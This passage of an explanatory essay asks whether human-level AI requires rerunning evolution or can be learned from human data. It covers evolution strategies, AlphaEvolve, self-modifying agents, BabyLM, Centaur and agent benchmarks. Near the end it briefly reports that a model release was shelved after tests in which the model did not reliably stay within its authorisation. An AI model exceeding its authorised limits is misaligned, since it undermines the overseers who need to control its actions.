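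The hardest operation, called EQU, compares two numbers bit by bit and outputs which bits match. Avida's programs had only one basic logical instruction, and EQU requires using it at least five times, along with instructions to move the numbers around. Lenski and colleagues gave the largest reward for EQU and smaller rewards for eight simpler operations. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, each with 3,600 programs. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of another 50 populations, even though these populations produced more distinct programs.

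EQU still evolved in some populations when Lenski and colleagues withdrew the reward for any one simpler operation, so no particular one was essential. Fitness also didn't always rise on the way to EQU. In the population they examined most closely, a mutation that cut a program's fitness by more than half came just before the one that produced EQU, and EQU stopped working if they reversed the harmful mutation.

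Avida shows that mutation and selection can build something that would be practically impossible to find in a single step. But Lenski and colleagues already knew how to build EQU out of simpler operations, so they could choose suitable rewards. Nobody has a list of the intermediate steps from a worm's nervous system to human cognition.

### Walking robots and learning rules

Salimans and colleagues compared evolution strategies (ES) with standard reinforcement learning on simulated robots and Atari video games. On the robot tasks, ES needed between 0.3 and 8 times as much experience to match a leading method that estimates gradients, and did worst on the harder hopping and walking tasks. On Atari, with about as much computation as a well-known competing method had used, ES did better than that method on 23 games and worse on 28.

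The main advantage of evolution strategies (ES) was speed. Computers that share the work of gradient-based training usually have to send each other whole gradients. With ES, each computer can generate the same random alterations, so they need to exchange only the scores. A simulated humanoid that took 11 hours to learn to walk on one 18-core machine took 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. Running trials at the same time shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

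These experiments evolved the weights of networks that people had designed. In 2020 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google went further with AutoML-Zero, which evolved the learning algorithm itself. Each candidate program had three parts, which set up its memory, made predictions, and learned from the right answers. All three began empty. Mutations added, removed or changed instructions from a list of basic mathematical operations, and the fitness function was accuracy on small learning problems.

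AutoML-Zero found simple linear models, and later small neural networks that learned by gradient descent. Its best program distinguished two kinds of object in small photographs 84% of the time, compared with 82% for a standard two-layer network. Blind evolutionary search had therefore rediscovered gradient descent, which usually outperforms it. Natural selection similarly produced brains that learn much faster than genomes change.

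The result was still small. Even on some easy problems, only about one in 10¹² programs was acceptable. Real and colleagues had supplied the three-part layout and operations suited to machine learning, such as multiplying matrices. A search that started without either would presumably have taken much longer.

### Evolving large language models

For years, most researchers assumed that ES could not optimize the billions of parameters in a large language model. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tried it for fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on a particular task. They used a number puzzle called Countdown, where a model might have to make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Each generation had only 30 altered copies of the model.

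Across seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, ES raised average accuracy by 36 percentage points. Two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, raised it by 18 and 21 points after the same number of trials. ES usually matched their results with less than a fifth as many trials.

The advantage was smaller when Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared ES and GRPO on a newer model with 4 billion parameters. These are their accuracy figures:

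| Task | Before fine-tuning | GRPO | ES, 100 generations | ES, 300 generations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| Reading comprehension | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

ES and GRPO reached similar accuracy, but after the first task ES had moved the model's parameters 87 times as far as GRPO had. Hoy and colleagues attribute the difference to ES taking a random walk in the many directions that hardly affect the task. By their formula, the distance travelled after T generations should be about α · √(dT/n), which comes to 87 after the first task with their settings. They measured 87.3. After four tasks the distance had doubled, as the formula predicts.

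Most of the movement was therefore noise, and mostly harmless, though perhaps not entirely. After training on all four tasks in turn, the ES model's score on a general knowledge test had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's had risen slightly. On a test of following instructions, the ES model's score rose and the GRPO model's fell. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) presents forgetting as a serious problem with the method. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes earlier findings of this kind to overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to its training examples, and finds that other abilities largely survive under suitable settings.

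Dailey and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800 small Sudoku puzzles for 500 generations, each with 30 altered copies. Partway through training, almost every copy did worse than its parent, yet the parent kept improving. This was surprising because Salimans and colleagues had called it crucial that alterations sometimes produce a better copy.

In a space with billions of dimensions, random alterations with the same σ are almost equally long, so they all do about the same amount of damage. The remaining differences in score still indicate which directions are better, and averaging preserves this signal while canceling much of the noise. When Dailey and colleagues followed only the best of the 30 copies, the model improved less. Smaller alterations produced some copies that beat the parent, but they also made the differences between copies harder to distinguish from noise and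 slowed training. Natural selection would do badly here because every copy in the population would be damaged, and there would be no undamaged parent to return to.

Researchers still disagree about how well ES suits such large models. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that searching all the parameters directly is ineffective and unstable, because random changes are nearly always at right angles to the useful directions, and proposes searching only a small set of promising directions. The claim that direct search is ineffective is hard to reconcile with the results on Countdown, although choosing better directions might well reduce the number of trials. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, think that the number of copies needed depends largely on how answers are scored. Training has often needed about 30 copies when answers are marked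 only right or wrong, but has worked with one when the score measures the probability the model assigned to the right answer.

### Starting without a pretrained model

Fine-tuning is a poor test of whether evolution could build a mind, because it starts from a model that has already learned most of its abilities. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to train a small language model from random weights. They gave the alterations to the weights a simple mathematical structure, which reduced the computation needed and let them score up to 1,048,576 copies of the model per generation on a single graphics processor.

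With the largest population, the model predicted text slightly better than a network of similar dimensions trained by gradient descent on the same amount of data per step (an error of 3.40 bits per character, compared with 3.58). But it took about 180 times as much processor time, and models with very small populations did much worse. The two networks also had different designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

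Thirty copies can be enough to improve a pretrained model with billions of parameters, while a far smaller model needed about a million to learn well from scratch. This is probably because many small changes to a pretrained model help with a new task. Qiu and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning depends on relatively few independent directions.

A factor of 180 is small compared with the 14 orders of magnitude between Grok 4's training compute and Cotra's evolution anchor. If that factor held for larger systems, evolving a network's weights might be feasible, but nobody knows whether it would. The model was also learning to predict text that people had written, which gave it a precise score at every step, and animals evolving from a worm-like ancestor have no such text to learn from.

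### Mutations written by a language model

Other researchers use language models to propose the mutations. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps a population of computer programs. Language models read some of the better ones and suggest changes. The system then runs and scores each new program and keeps the best for the next round.

One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results is a faster way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. Google DeepMind (2025) reported a method that takes 48. AlphaEvolve mutated a search procedure rather than the multiplication method itself. It started from a bare outline of a program, and after 15 mutations the resulting procedure found the new method by gradient descent.

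AlphaEvolve's mutations come from models that have learned from an enormous amount of human code and mathematics, so they aren't blind, the term biologists use for mutations that arise without regard to whether they will help. The figure of 15 mutations therefore doesn't show that artificial evolution can do in 15 mutations what would take nature millions. AutoML-Zero, whose mutations were random, had to try vast numbers of programs to find much simpler algorithms.

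People also contribute a great deal to each search. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) lists expert instructions, a starting program and a program that scores the results. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve also works only on problems where a computer can evaluate each candidate. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* adds that a computer or an expert must confirm that a mathematical discovery is correct.

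Multiplication is ideal for this kind of search because a computer can quickly check a proposed method and count its steps. General intelligence is a much worse target, because an evaluator would have to detect small improvements in it, be hard to game, and use little enough compute to run millions of times. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares AlphaEvolve's loop to natural selection, with the evaluator as the fitness function. But nobody had to write a fitness function for animals, because selection depended on whether they left descendants.

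Systems like AlphaEvolve are no longer built by only one company. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which is open source, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same idea to AI agents that write software. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible to find, so *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces them with tests. An agent modifies its own code, and the system tests the result on programming tasks. Agents that still work go into an archive, even if they aren't the best so far, and the system chooses later parents from that archive.

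After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the test problems from the SWE-bench benchmark, compared with 20% for the first agent. The improvements included better tools for viewing and editing files. The language model inside the agents stayed the same, so evolution improved how the agents used an existing intelligence rather than producing a new one.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by how well their whole line of descendants performs. A mediocre agent may have excellent descendants, and a rerun of evolution would face the same difficulty in choosing between worms. But the method has to produce some descendants before it can judge their ancestor, which takes a short time for software agents but took hundreds of millions of years for worms.

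In the original system, the agents couldn't change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a 2026 system that makes the procedure for modifying agents editable as well and has improved performance in several fields. People still choose the tasks by which they judge success.

### Why artificial evolution runs out of novelty

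Even with a good search method, a rerun of evolution would fail if it stopped producing anything new. An evolutionary process that never stops producing new forms is called open-ended. Life on Earth has produced new kinds of organism for billions of years, while artificial evolution tends to produce a burst of new forms followed by minor variations. The biologist Thomas Ray saw this pattern in Tierra, a world of self-copying programs that he built around 1990. Parasites that used other programs' copying instructions soon appeared, followed by hosts that could resist them, but major innovations eventually stopped appearing.

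In 1998 Mark Bedau and colleagues tried to measure the difference. They tracked how many new components appeared in an evolving system and how long each one persisted, then compared this with a copy of the system in which survival was random, to discount components that persisted only by luck. By this measure, adaptive innovation kept growing in the fossil record but not in Echo, the artificial world they tested. Alastair Channon later reported that his own simulated world, Geb, passed the test. The test may be too easy, since Geb produced nothing remotely as complex as an insect.

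Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman think the usual fitness function is part of the problem, because the intermediate steps towards an ambitious goal often don't resemble the goal. They evolved controllers for a simulated robot in mazes where the direct route towards the exit led into dead ends. In the hardest maze, 3 out of 40 runs succeeded when robots were rewarded for getting closer to the exit, compared with 39 out of 40 when they were rewarded only for ending up somewhere new.

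In 2019 Jeff Clune proposed that algorithms could produce AI by searching for network designs, learning rules and training environments all at once, and thought this might be the fastest route to general AI. He, Stanley, Lehman and Rui Wang had already built a small example called POET, which invents obstacle courses for two-legged walkers while it trains them. It keeps courses that are neither too easy nor too hard, and moves walkers between courses. One walker that shuffled along on its knee learned to stand up on a course with stumps, then walked better when it returned to flat ground. POET also solved courses that ES couldn't solve by training on them directly.

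Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2024 that the ingredients for open-ended AI are now available. They call a system open-ended if an observer keeps finding its products novel and learnable. Products are novel if they become harder to predict from what the observer has already seen, and learnable if seeing more of them makes them easier to predict. Random noise isn't learnable, because seeing more of it doesn't help the observer predict it. A language model trained on a fixed collection of text eventually stops producing anything novel, because an observer who watched for long enough would learn everything it could produce. But Hughes and colleagues think such models could guide an open-ended search, because they have learned what people find interesting. Clune and Stanley have worked on systems that do this, called OMNI, in which a language model selects tasks worth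 learning.

The evidence so far doesn't show that any of this solves the problem. Novelty search did well in the maze partly because there are few places for a robot to end up, and trying them all soon leads to the exit. A robot with a more complicated body can keep finding new ways to fall over without learning to walk. POET's original courses varied in only a few features, such as the height of stumps and the width of gaps, so it was bound to run out of new ones. A 2020 version with more flexible terrain lasted longer, but its walkers still only learned to walk. A language model that judges what is interesting might keep a search going for much longer, or might confine it to ideas people have already had. No experiment can prove that a system will never stall, because every run ends.

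These failures may partly reflect the small size of the artificial worlds. Real cells can also be slow to produce a major innovation when their surroundings are simple and constant. Lenski has kept twelve populations of bacteria in simple flasks since 1988, and they have kept adapting. Every flask contained citrate, but only one population has evolved the ability to feed on it in the presence of oxygen, which took more than 30,000 generations. Richer surroundings might help artificial evolution too, but they would require more computation.

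A rerun of evolution would only have to keep producing novelty until it reached human-level intelligence. Even that would require a far longer series of innovations than any artificial system has produced from a blind start, and nobody knows how much larger or richer a simulated world would have to be to sustain it.

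## Learning from human data instead of repeating evolution

Developers pretrained the most capable AI systems on human text, so they didn't have to simulate evolution.

During pretraining, a network processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights to reduce a penalty, which is larger the less probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the text is "The bill came to £84, so each of the four friends paid £". A network that has only memorised common phrases might favour a round number, while one that can divide will put most of its probability on 21. Training therefore favours weights that carry out division, and the network can acquire them without evolving from ancestors that needed to count.

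But people write down their conclusions far more often than the thinking that led to them, so a network has to infer much of that thinking.

### Pretraining as "crappy evolution"

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, calls pretraining "crappy evolution" in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). Evolution builds much into an animal before birth, but Karpathy says he doesn't know how to run that process on a computer. He considers imitating internet documents a practical way to reach a similar starting point, a network that already has some knowledge and intelligence and that developers can train further. He thinks the result is more like a ghost than an animal because it comes from mimicking people.

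Patel objects that evolution doesn't give an animal much knowledge. The genome is too small to specify the brain's connections, so it must mostly pass on a way of learning. Karpathy replies that a network picks up facts during pretraining and, separately, develops internal procedures for recognising and continuing patterns. These procedures allow in-context learning, in which a model uses information in its prompt without any change to its weights. For example, someone can invent a plural ending, show the model three nouns that use it, and ask for the plural of a fourth. Karpathy suspects that models rely too much on the facts and so do badly on unfamiliar problems. He would like to remove most of the facts and keep the procedures as a "cognitive core", but it is unclear whether the procedures would work as well without most of the facts.

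Pretraining may keep so many facts because a model's weights can store far more than the genome can. Patel calculates that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 stores only about 0.07 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens in its training data. That is severe compression, but at 16 bits per parameter the weights still take up 140 gigabytes, or 200 times the size of the human genome. The weights have plenty of room for details the genome could not hold, such as the dates of battles, so pretraining is under much less pressure than evolution was to keep only general ways of learning.

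The same model keeps about 320 kilobytes of working data for each token in its prompt, roughly 35 million times as much as it stores per training token. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago and the prompt to working memory.

### Evolution or childhood?

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares a training run to what a person learns in a lifetime, rather than to evolution. He compares the code that engineers write for the run to the genome. In his comparison, the engineers take the place of evolution, so nothing inside the computer corresponds to it.

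Byrnes expects people to keep designing learning algorithms. He argues that automated search is the best way to find a program that is very complicated but quick to run, such as an image classifier, which has to encode what countless objects look like and can be tested thousands of times a second. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may take weeks to test on a supercomputer, and it rests on a few simple principles that people can work out. AutoML-Zero's results fit this view, since a blind search through vast numbers of programs rediscovered only small learning methods that people already had.

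He also doubted that a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, would be enough for human-level AI. Its weights stop changing after training, whereas a person thinking about a hard question learns along the way and builds on what she has just understood. This objection has become weaker because newer models write out long chains of reasoning and can build on their earlier conclusions, as long as these fit in the prompt. But they still don't learn a job over several months as an employee does.

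Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, also compares AI training to learning within a lifetime, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden jump in AI abilities, like the jump in human abilities once culture took off. Pope argues that the human jump happened because culture let people pass on what they learned, whereas nearly everything animals had learned before then died with them. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. So even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

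That figure is a guess, since nobody knows what fraction culture preserves or whether one update in a brain achieves as much as one generation of selection. The contrast with other animals is also overstated, because young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching their mothers. But Pope's main point helps explain why the shortcut works. A model trained on text starts with what thousands of generations passed on, so its training doesn't have to reproduce the evolution of a species that invents writing.

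Neither comparison fits exactly, since training has to do some of the work of evolution as well as the work of childhood.

### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks learning from human data is the wrong approach. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argues that language models learn what a person would say, whereas an intelligent system needs to learn what will happen. An infant waves its arms, sees the result and adjusts, but a language model doesn't adjust its weights when a user's reply is unexpected. Sutton also says that language models have no goal, and therefore no standard by which one answer is better than another.

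This criticism applies much more to pretraining than to finished systems. Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, which provides a goal and a right answer. Patel mentions a model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replies that mathematics is different because a system can calculate the consequences of its assumptions, whereas it has to learn how the physical world behaves by acting in it.

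He also expects systems that start from human knowledge to lose eventually to systems that learn from their own experience. Go supports this view. AlphaGo learned first from human games, but in 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself and beat an earlier version of AlphaGo 100 games to none. However, a Go program can play millions of games in a few days, and each game has a clear winner. Trial and error in medicine would be slow and harm patients, so there is a strong case for starting with what doctors have written.

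Sutton's deeper disagreement is about what makes intelligence hard. He thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would almost understand human intelligence, and that language is "a small veneer on the surface". Patel answers that no squirrel can make a semiconductor, and points to Henrich's work on cumulative culture. Sutton accepts that people learn from their elders, but considers this a small addition to learning by trial and error. That addition may well have been a small change to the brain, but nearly everything people want from human-level AI, such as law, engineering and medicine, depends on it.

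### How much a child hears

Language models need far more words than children do. Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, according to Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, which makes fewer than 100 million by age 13. Modern language models typically train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) converts several training sets into years of listening, on the more generous assumption that a child hears 30,000 words a day and that a token is about one word:

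| Training data | Tokens | Years of listening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BabyLM, smaller set | 10 million | 1 |
| BabyLM, larger set | 100 million | 9 |
| BERT (2018) | 3.5 billion | 320 |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 8 billion | 730 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters (2024) | 9 trillion | 821,250 |

At the rates that Warstadt and colleagues use, the last row would be between 1.3 and 4.5 million years. The resemblance to the age of *Homo* is a coincidence. One listener would need that long to hear everything in the training data, but our ancestors did not pass on what they heard through their genes.

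The comparison also leaves out that children see, touch and move, and that the people around them respond to them. But children born blind learn to talk at roughly the usual age, so sight can't explain most of the difference.

The difference is also not a fixed property of neural networks. One common grammar test gives a model pairs of sentences that differ slightly, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and checks whether it gives the correct one a higher probability. Guessing would score about 50%. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that a network with 160 million parameters scored 74% after training on about 230 billion words, some 2,300 times as many as a child hears by 13. A network with 410 million parameters scored 80.5%, so network size still made a difference even with this much text.

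The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests how well researchers can train language models on roughly the number of words a child encounters. Its two main tracks allowed 10 million and 100 million words of training text. More than half of the text was transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40% was intended or suitable for children. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) notes that the challenge has a practical aim as well as a scientific one, since methods that make good use of 100 million words might reduce the cost of training on trillions.

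The best entries in the first year used a network design called LTG-BERT, and on the challenge's tests they outperformed Llama 2, which had trained on trillions of words. The tests covered grammar, language understanding after further training, and the networks' inductive biases. So for these skills, better design made up for having less than one ten-thousandth as much data. Many entrants tried presenting easy material before hard material because it resembles childhood, but this mostly didn't help.

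The winners didn't necessarily learn language as children do. The rules counted each word of text only once, even if a model trained on it many times. Llama 2 also has a great deal of knowledge that the tests didn't measure. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard between the ages of 6 and 36 months. With more data, the models improved acceptably at grammar, but they improved less at tasks about meaning and world knowledge than models trained on synthetic text did. That isn't surprising, because a transcript of "put it over there" doesn't record what "it" was or where the speaker was pointing.

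### Children learn faster as they go

The psychologist Michael Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, looked for the source of the difference in how vocabularies grow. He pictures each word as a bucket that fills by one drop whenever the child hears it. When the bucket is full, the child starts to say the word. In his model, the odds that a child says a particular word at age t are

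odds = C · t^κ

where C depends on the child and the word. If κ is 1, every drop is the same size. If κ is larger, later drops are bigger, so the child gets more out of each word she hears.

Frank fitted the model to parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, and found values of κ between 10.6 and 13.3. If an 18-month-old has a 10% chance of saying a certain word, the chance at 24 months would be 13% with a κ of 1 and 72% with a κ of 11. He then trained GPT-2 networks on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard, and found that their κ stayed close to 1.

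Frank offers two explanations for the children's acceleration. Their brains mature, which improves memory and speeds up processing, and they get better at learning by using the words and grammar they already know to work out new ones. He can't tell from these data how much each contributes. Parents' reports also reflect how well a child can pronounce words, which improves with age and has no counterpart in a network. Still, better pronunciation alone seems unlikely to produce such a large difference.

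If maturation is the main cause, part of a child's learning efficiency comes from a timetable in her genes. Engineers would need a substitute for that timetable to build a machine that learns as children do, but not to build one that performs well at tasks for which people have already written trillions of words. Inefficient training becomes a serious obstacle to human-level AI only where records are scarce, as with manual skills and the private business of most workplaces.

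### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on records of human behaviour in psychology experiments. The dataset, Psych-101, contains more than ten million decisions from 160 experiments on topics such as memory, learning and gambling. The researchers wrote out each participant's session in English and trained the model to predict every choice from the text before it. They called the result Centaur and proposed it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

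Centaur's score depended on the probability it gave to the choices people actually made. A model that gives each of these choices a probability of 80% gets a penalty of 0.22 per choice, while one that splits its probability evenly between two options gets 0.69. On participants left out of its training, Centaur scored better than the original Llama and, in nearly every experiment, better than models psychologists had designed for the task.

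In one of these experiments, the two-step task, a participant chooses between two rockets. Each usually flies to its own planet, but 30% of the time it goes to the other one. The participant then chooses one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure. The chances of treasure slowly change. If a rocket flies to its unusual planet and the participant finds treasure there, someone who repeats whatever worked will take the same rocket again, while someone who plans will take the other rocket, because it usually goes to the planet with the treasure. People's choices show a mixture of both strategies. Centaur still predicted them well when Binz and colleagues replaced the rockets with magic carpets, a version that was not in its training data.

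Wei Liu and Nai Ding, in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur had understood the tasks. In one test, they replaced the task description with an instruction to choose option A. A person would choose A, so a good model of people should predict A. Centaur still favoured the answers from the original experiments, which suggests that it had learned patterns in the data that don't depend on the instructions. But this may be weaker evidence against Centaur if the text still included a participant's earlier choices. Those choices would show someone ignoring the instruction, so it would be reasonable to predict that this person would keep ignoring it.

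In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) criticise treating a model's ability to predict behaviour as an explanation of that behaviour. They gave other language models, without fine-tuning, an example of how rewards worked in the two-step task and had each complete 150 trials. Some of these models fitted human choices about as well as Centaur. Da Pelo and colleagues call the comparison descriptive because they estimated the probabilities by sampling answers, whereas Binz and colleagues read them directly from Centaur. The comparison covers only one of the 160 experiments, but it makes Centaur's success on that task look less special.

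Binz and colleagues also reported that fine-tuning made Centaur's internal states better at predicting participants' brain activity. Da Pelo and colleagues point out that this advantage over the original Llama shrinks in the network's deeper layers. They also found high similarity to the brain scans with a method that didn't use the language model's internal states, so high similarity doesn't show that a model works like a brain.

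Da Pelo and colleagues then compared Centaur's workings with what psychologists think people do in the two-step task, which is to learn from each reward, plan using the chances of reaching each planet, and hold information in a small and leaky working memory. They credited Centaur only with holding information, and not with learning from rewards, because its weights don't change during the task. That seems too strict. Karpathy mentions research in which networks with fixed weights appeared to carry out something like gradient descent within the prompt. Centaur might learn from rewards in a similar way, so its fixed weights alone don't show that it isn't learning.

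### Do careful tests expose a decoy?

Van Rooij and colleagues predict that a rigorous and unbiased test of any existing system would quickly show that it behaves qualitatively differently from people. If an AI seems very human-like, they write, "you are not testing it critically enough". They also warn that the choice of measure can create apparent abilities. For example, if a test gives no credit for partly correct answers, steady improvement can look like a sudden new skill.

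Van Rooij and colleagues had in mind failures like the one Liu and Ding found, but they also made the stronger claim that existing systems fail to match human behaviour even slightly better than chance. On Psych-101, Centaur does much better than chance with people who weren't in its training data. The 160 laboratory tasks, most with a few possible responses, are nothing like the full range of human situations, so Centaur's success doesn't refute their theorem. For the same reason, their stronger claim needs evidence from outside the laboratory, which they haven't provided.

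A fair test would compare how often a model agrees with people to how often people agree with each other. If two people make the same choice 70% of the time and a model agrees with each of them 68% of the time, the model is nearly as human-like as another person on that measure. It is much less human-like if its agreement is 68% on ordinary questions but falls to 20% on strange ones where people still agree with each other. Centaur's critics have shown that the strange questions matter, but nobody has made this comparison across a wide range of everyday behaviour.

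### New games and long tasks

A system can pass tests of human-level performance in ways no person would, and a high score may come from having seen similar questions in training. The Association for Psychological Science article *What Do Human and Machine Minds Have to Offer Each Other?* (2026) reports computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's argument that researchers should test a system on variations of a task it has never seen, and find out why it succeeds or fails.

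ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of this kind. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve every game, though a typical person might not solve all of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives 0.50% as the best score by a leading AI model when the benchmark came out in March. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published in September, reports a score of 62.7%.

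That score comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The same model scored 99.9% with a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its prompt. ARC Prize treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other models. The higher one suggests that much of the remaining difficulty was keeping track of earlier moves. People also do better at long puzzles with a notebook, so it's debatable which figure is the fairer comparison with people.

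Sceptics who took the March score as evidence that language models can't handle anything new now need another argument. They could say that developers had six months to train models on similar games, which may explain some of the rise, but a person who practised similar games would improve too. ARC Prize doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is a general intelligence.

Long tasks test whether a system can notice its mistakes and stick to a plan. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person, and measures the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (2025), though METR later lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts it at 16 hours or more for an early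 version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but METR doesn't consider measurements above 16 hours reliable because it has too few tasks that long.

A 50% success rate would be poor for an employee. If a system has a 50% chance of completing each stage of a three-stage project, it will finish the project without help in only one attempt out of eight. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

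Reliability also includes staying within limits. An employee who did excellent work but kept breaking into rooms she had been told to stay out of would not keep her job. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorisation, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

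### What the tests leave out

Benchmarks tend to use tasks that a computer can mark, and models have improved quickly at these. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026 on a corrected version of the set. Developers can also use automatic marking to train models, so we should expect models to be better at these tasks than at choosing a research question or calming an angry customer.

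Most benchmark tasks are also self-contained. A new employee may start out less useful than a language model and become much more useful within months, because she learns who knows what and which rules people actually follow. Karpathy and Patel both consider the lack of this kind of continual learning a major gap in language models. A benchmark that starts each task afresh can't measure the gap and may even hide it, because the person whose completion time defines a task's length is often new to the job too.

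Physical skill is missing too, but researchers usually define human-level AI by its performance on cognitive tasks. People disagree about which tasks count as cognitive. A surgeon's judgement about how hard to pull on a thread seems partly cognitive, for example, and very little text describes it. These results show that training on human data, followed by practice on problems with checkable answers, can produce systems that match or exceed skilled people over a wide range of tasks, but not that the same method will cover abilities that people neither write down nor know how to grade.

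### Copying the brain

Engineers might recover those unrecorded abilities by copying the brain that has them. This would need a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and enough other information to simulate how they behave. Researchers published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, and in 2024 the FlyWire project completed a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the fly's wiring in a simple simulation, which correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to sugar and make the fly extend its mouthparts. But the simulation covers only a few reflexes, in a brain that doesn't change with experience. Nobody has simulated a worm that does everything a living one does, and so far copying has produced nothing close to the abilities of a language model. A wiring map doesn't show how strong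 each connection is, how chemicals such as dopamine change the way neurons respond, or how connections change with experience. For mammals, the maps are also tiny. In 2025 the MICrONS project mapped about one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, and a human brain is more than a million times larger.
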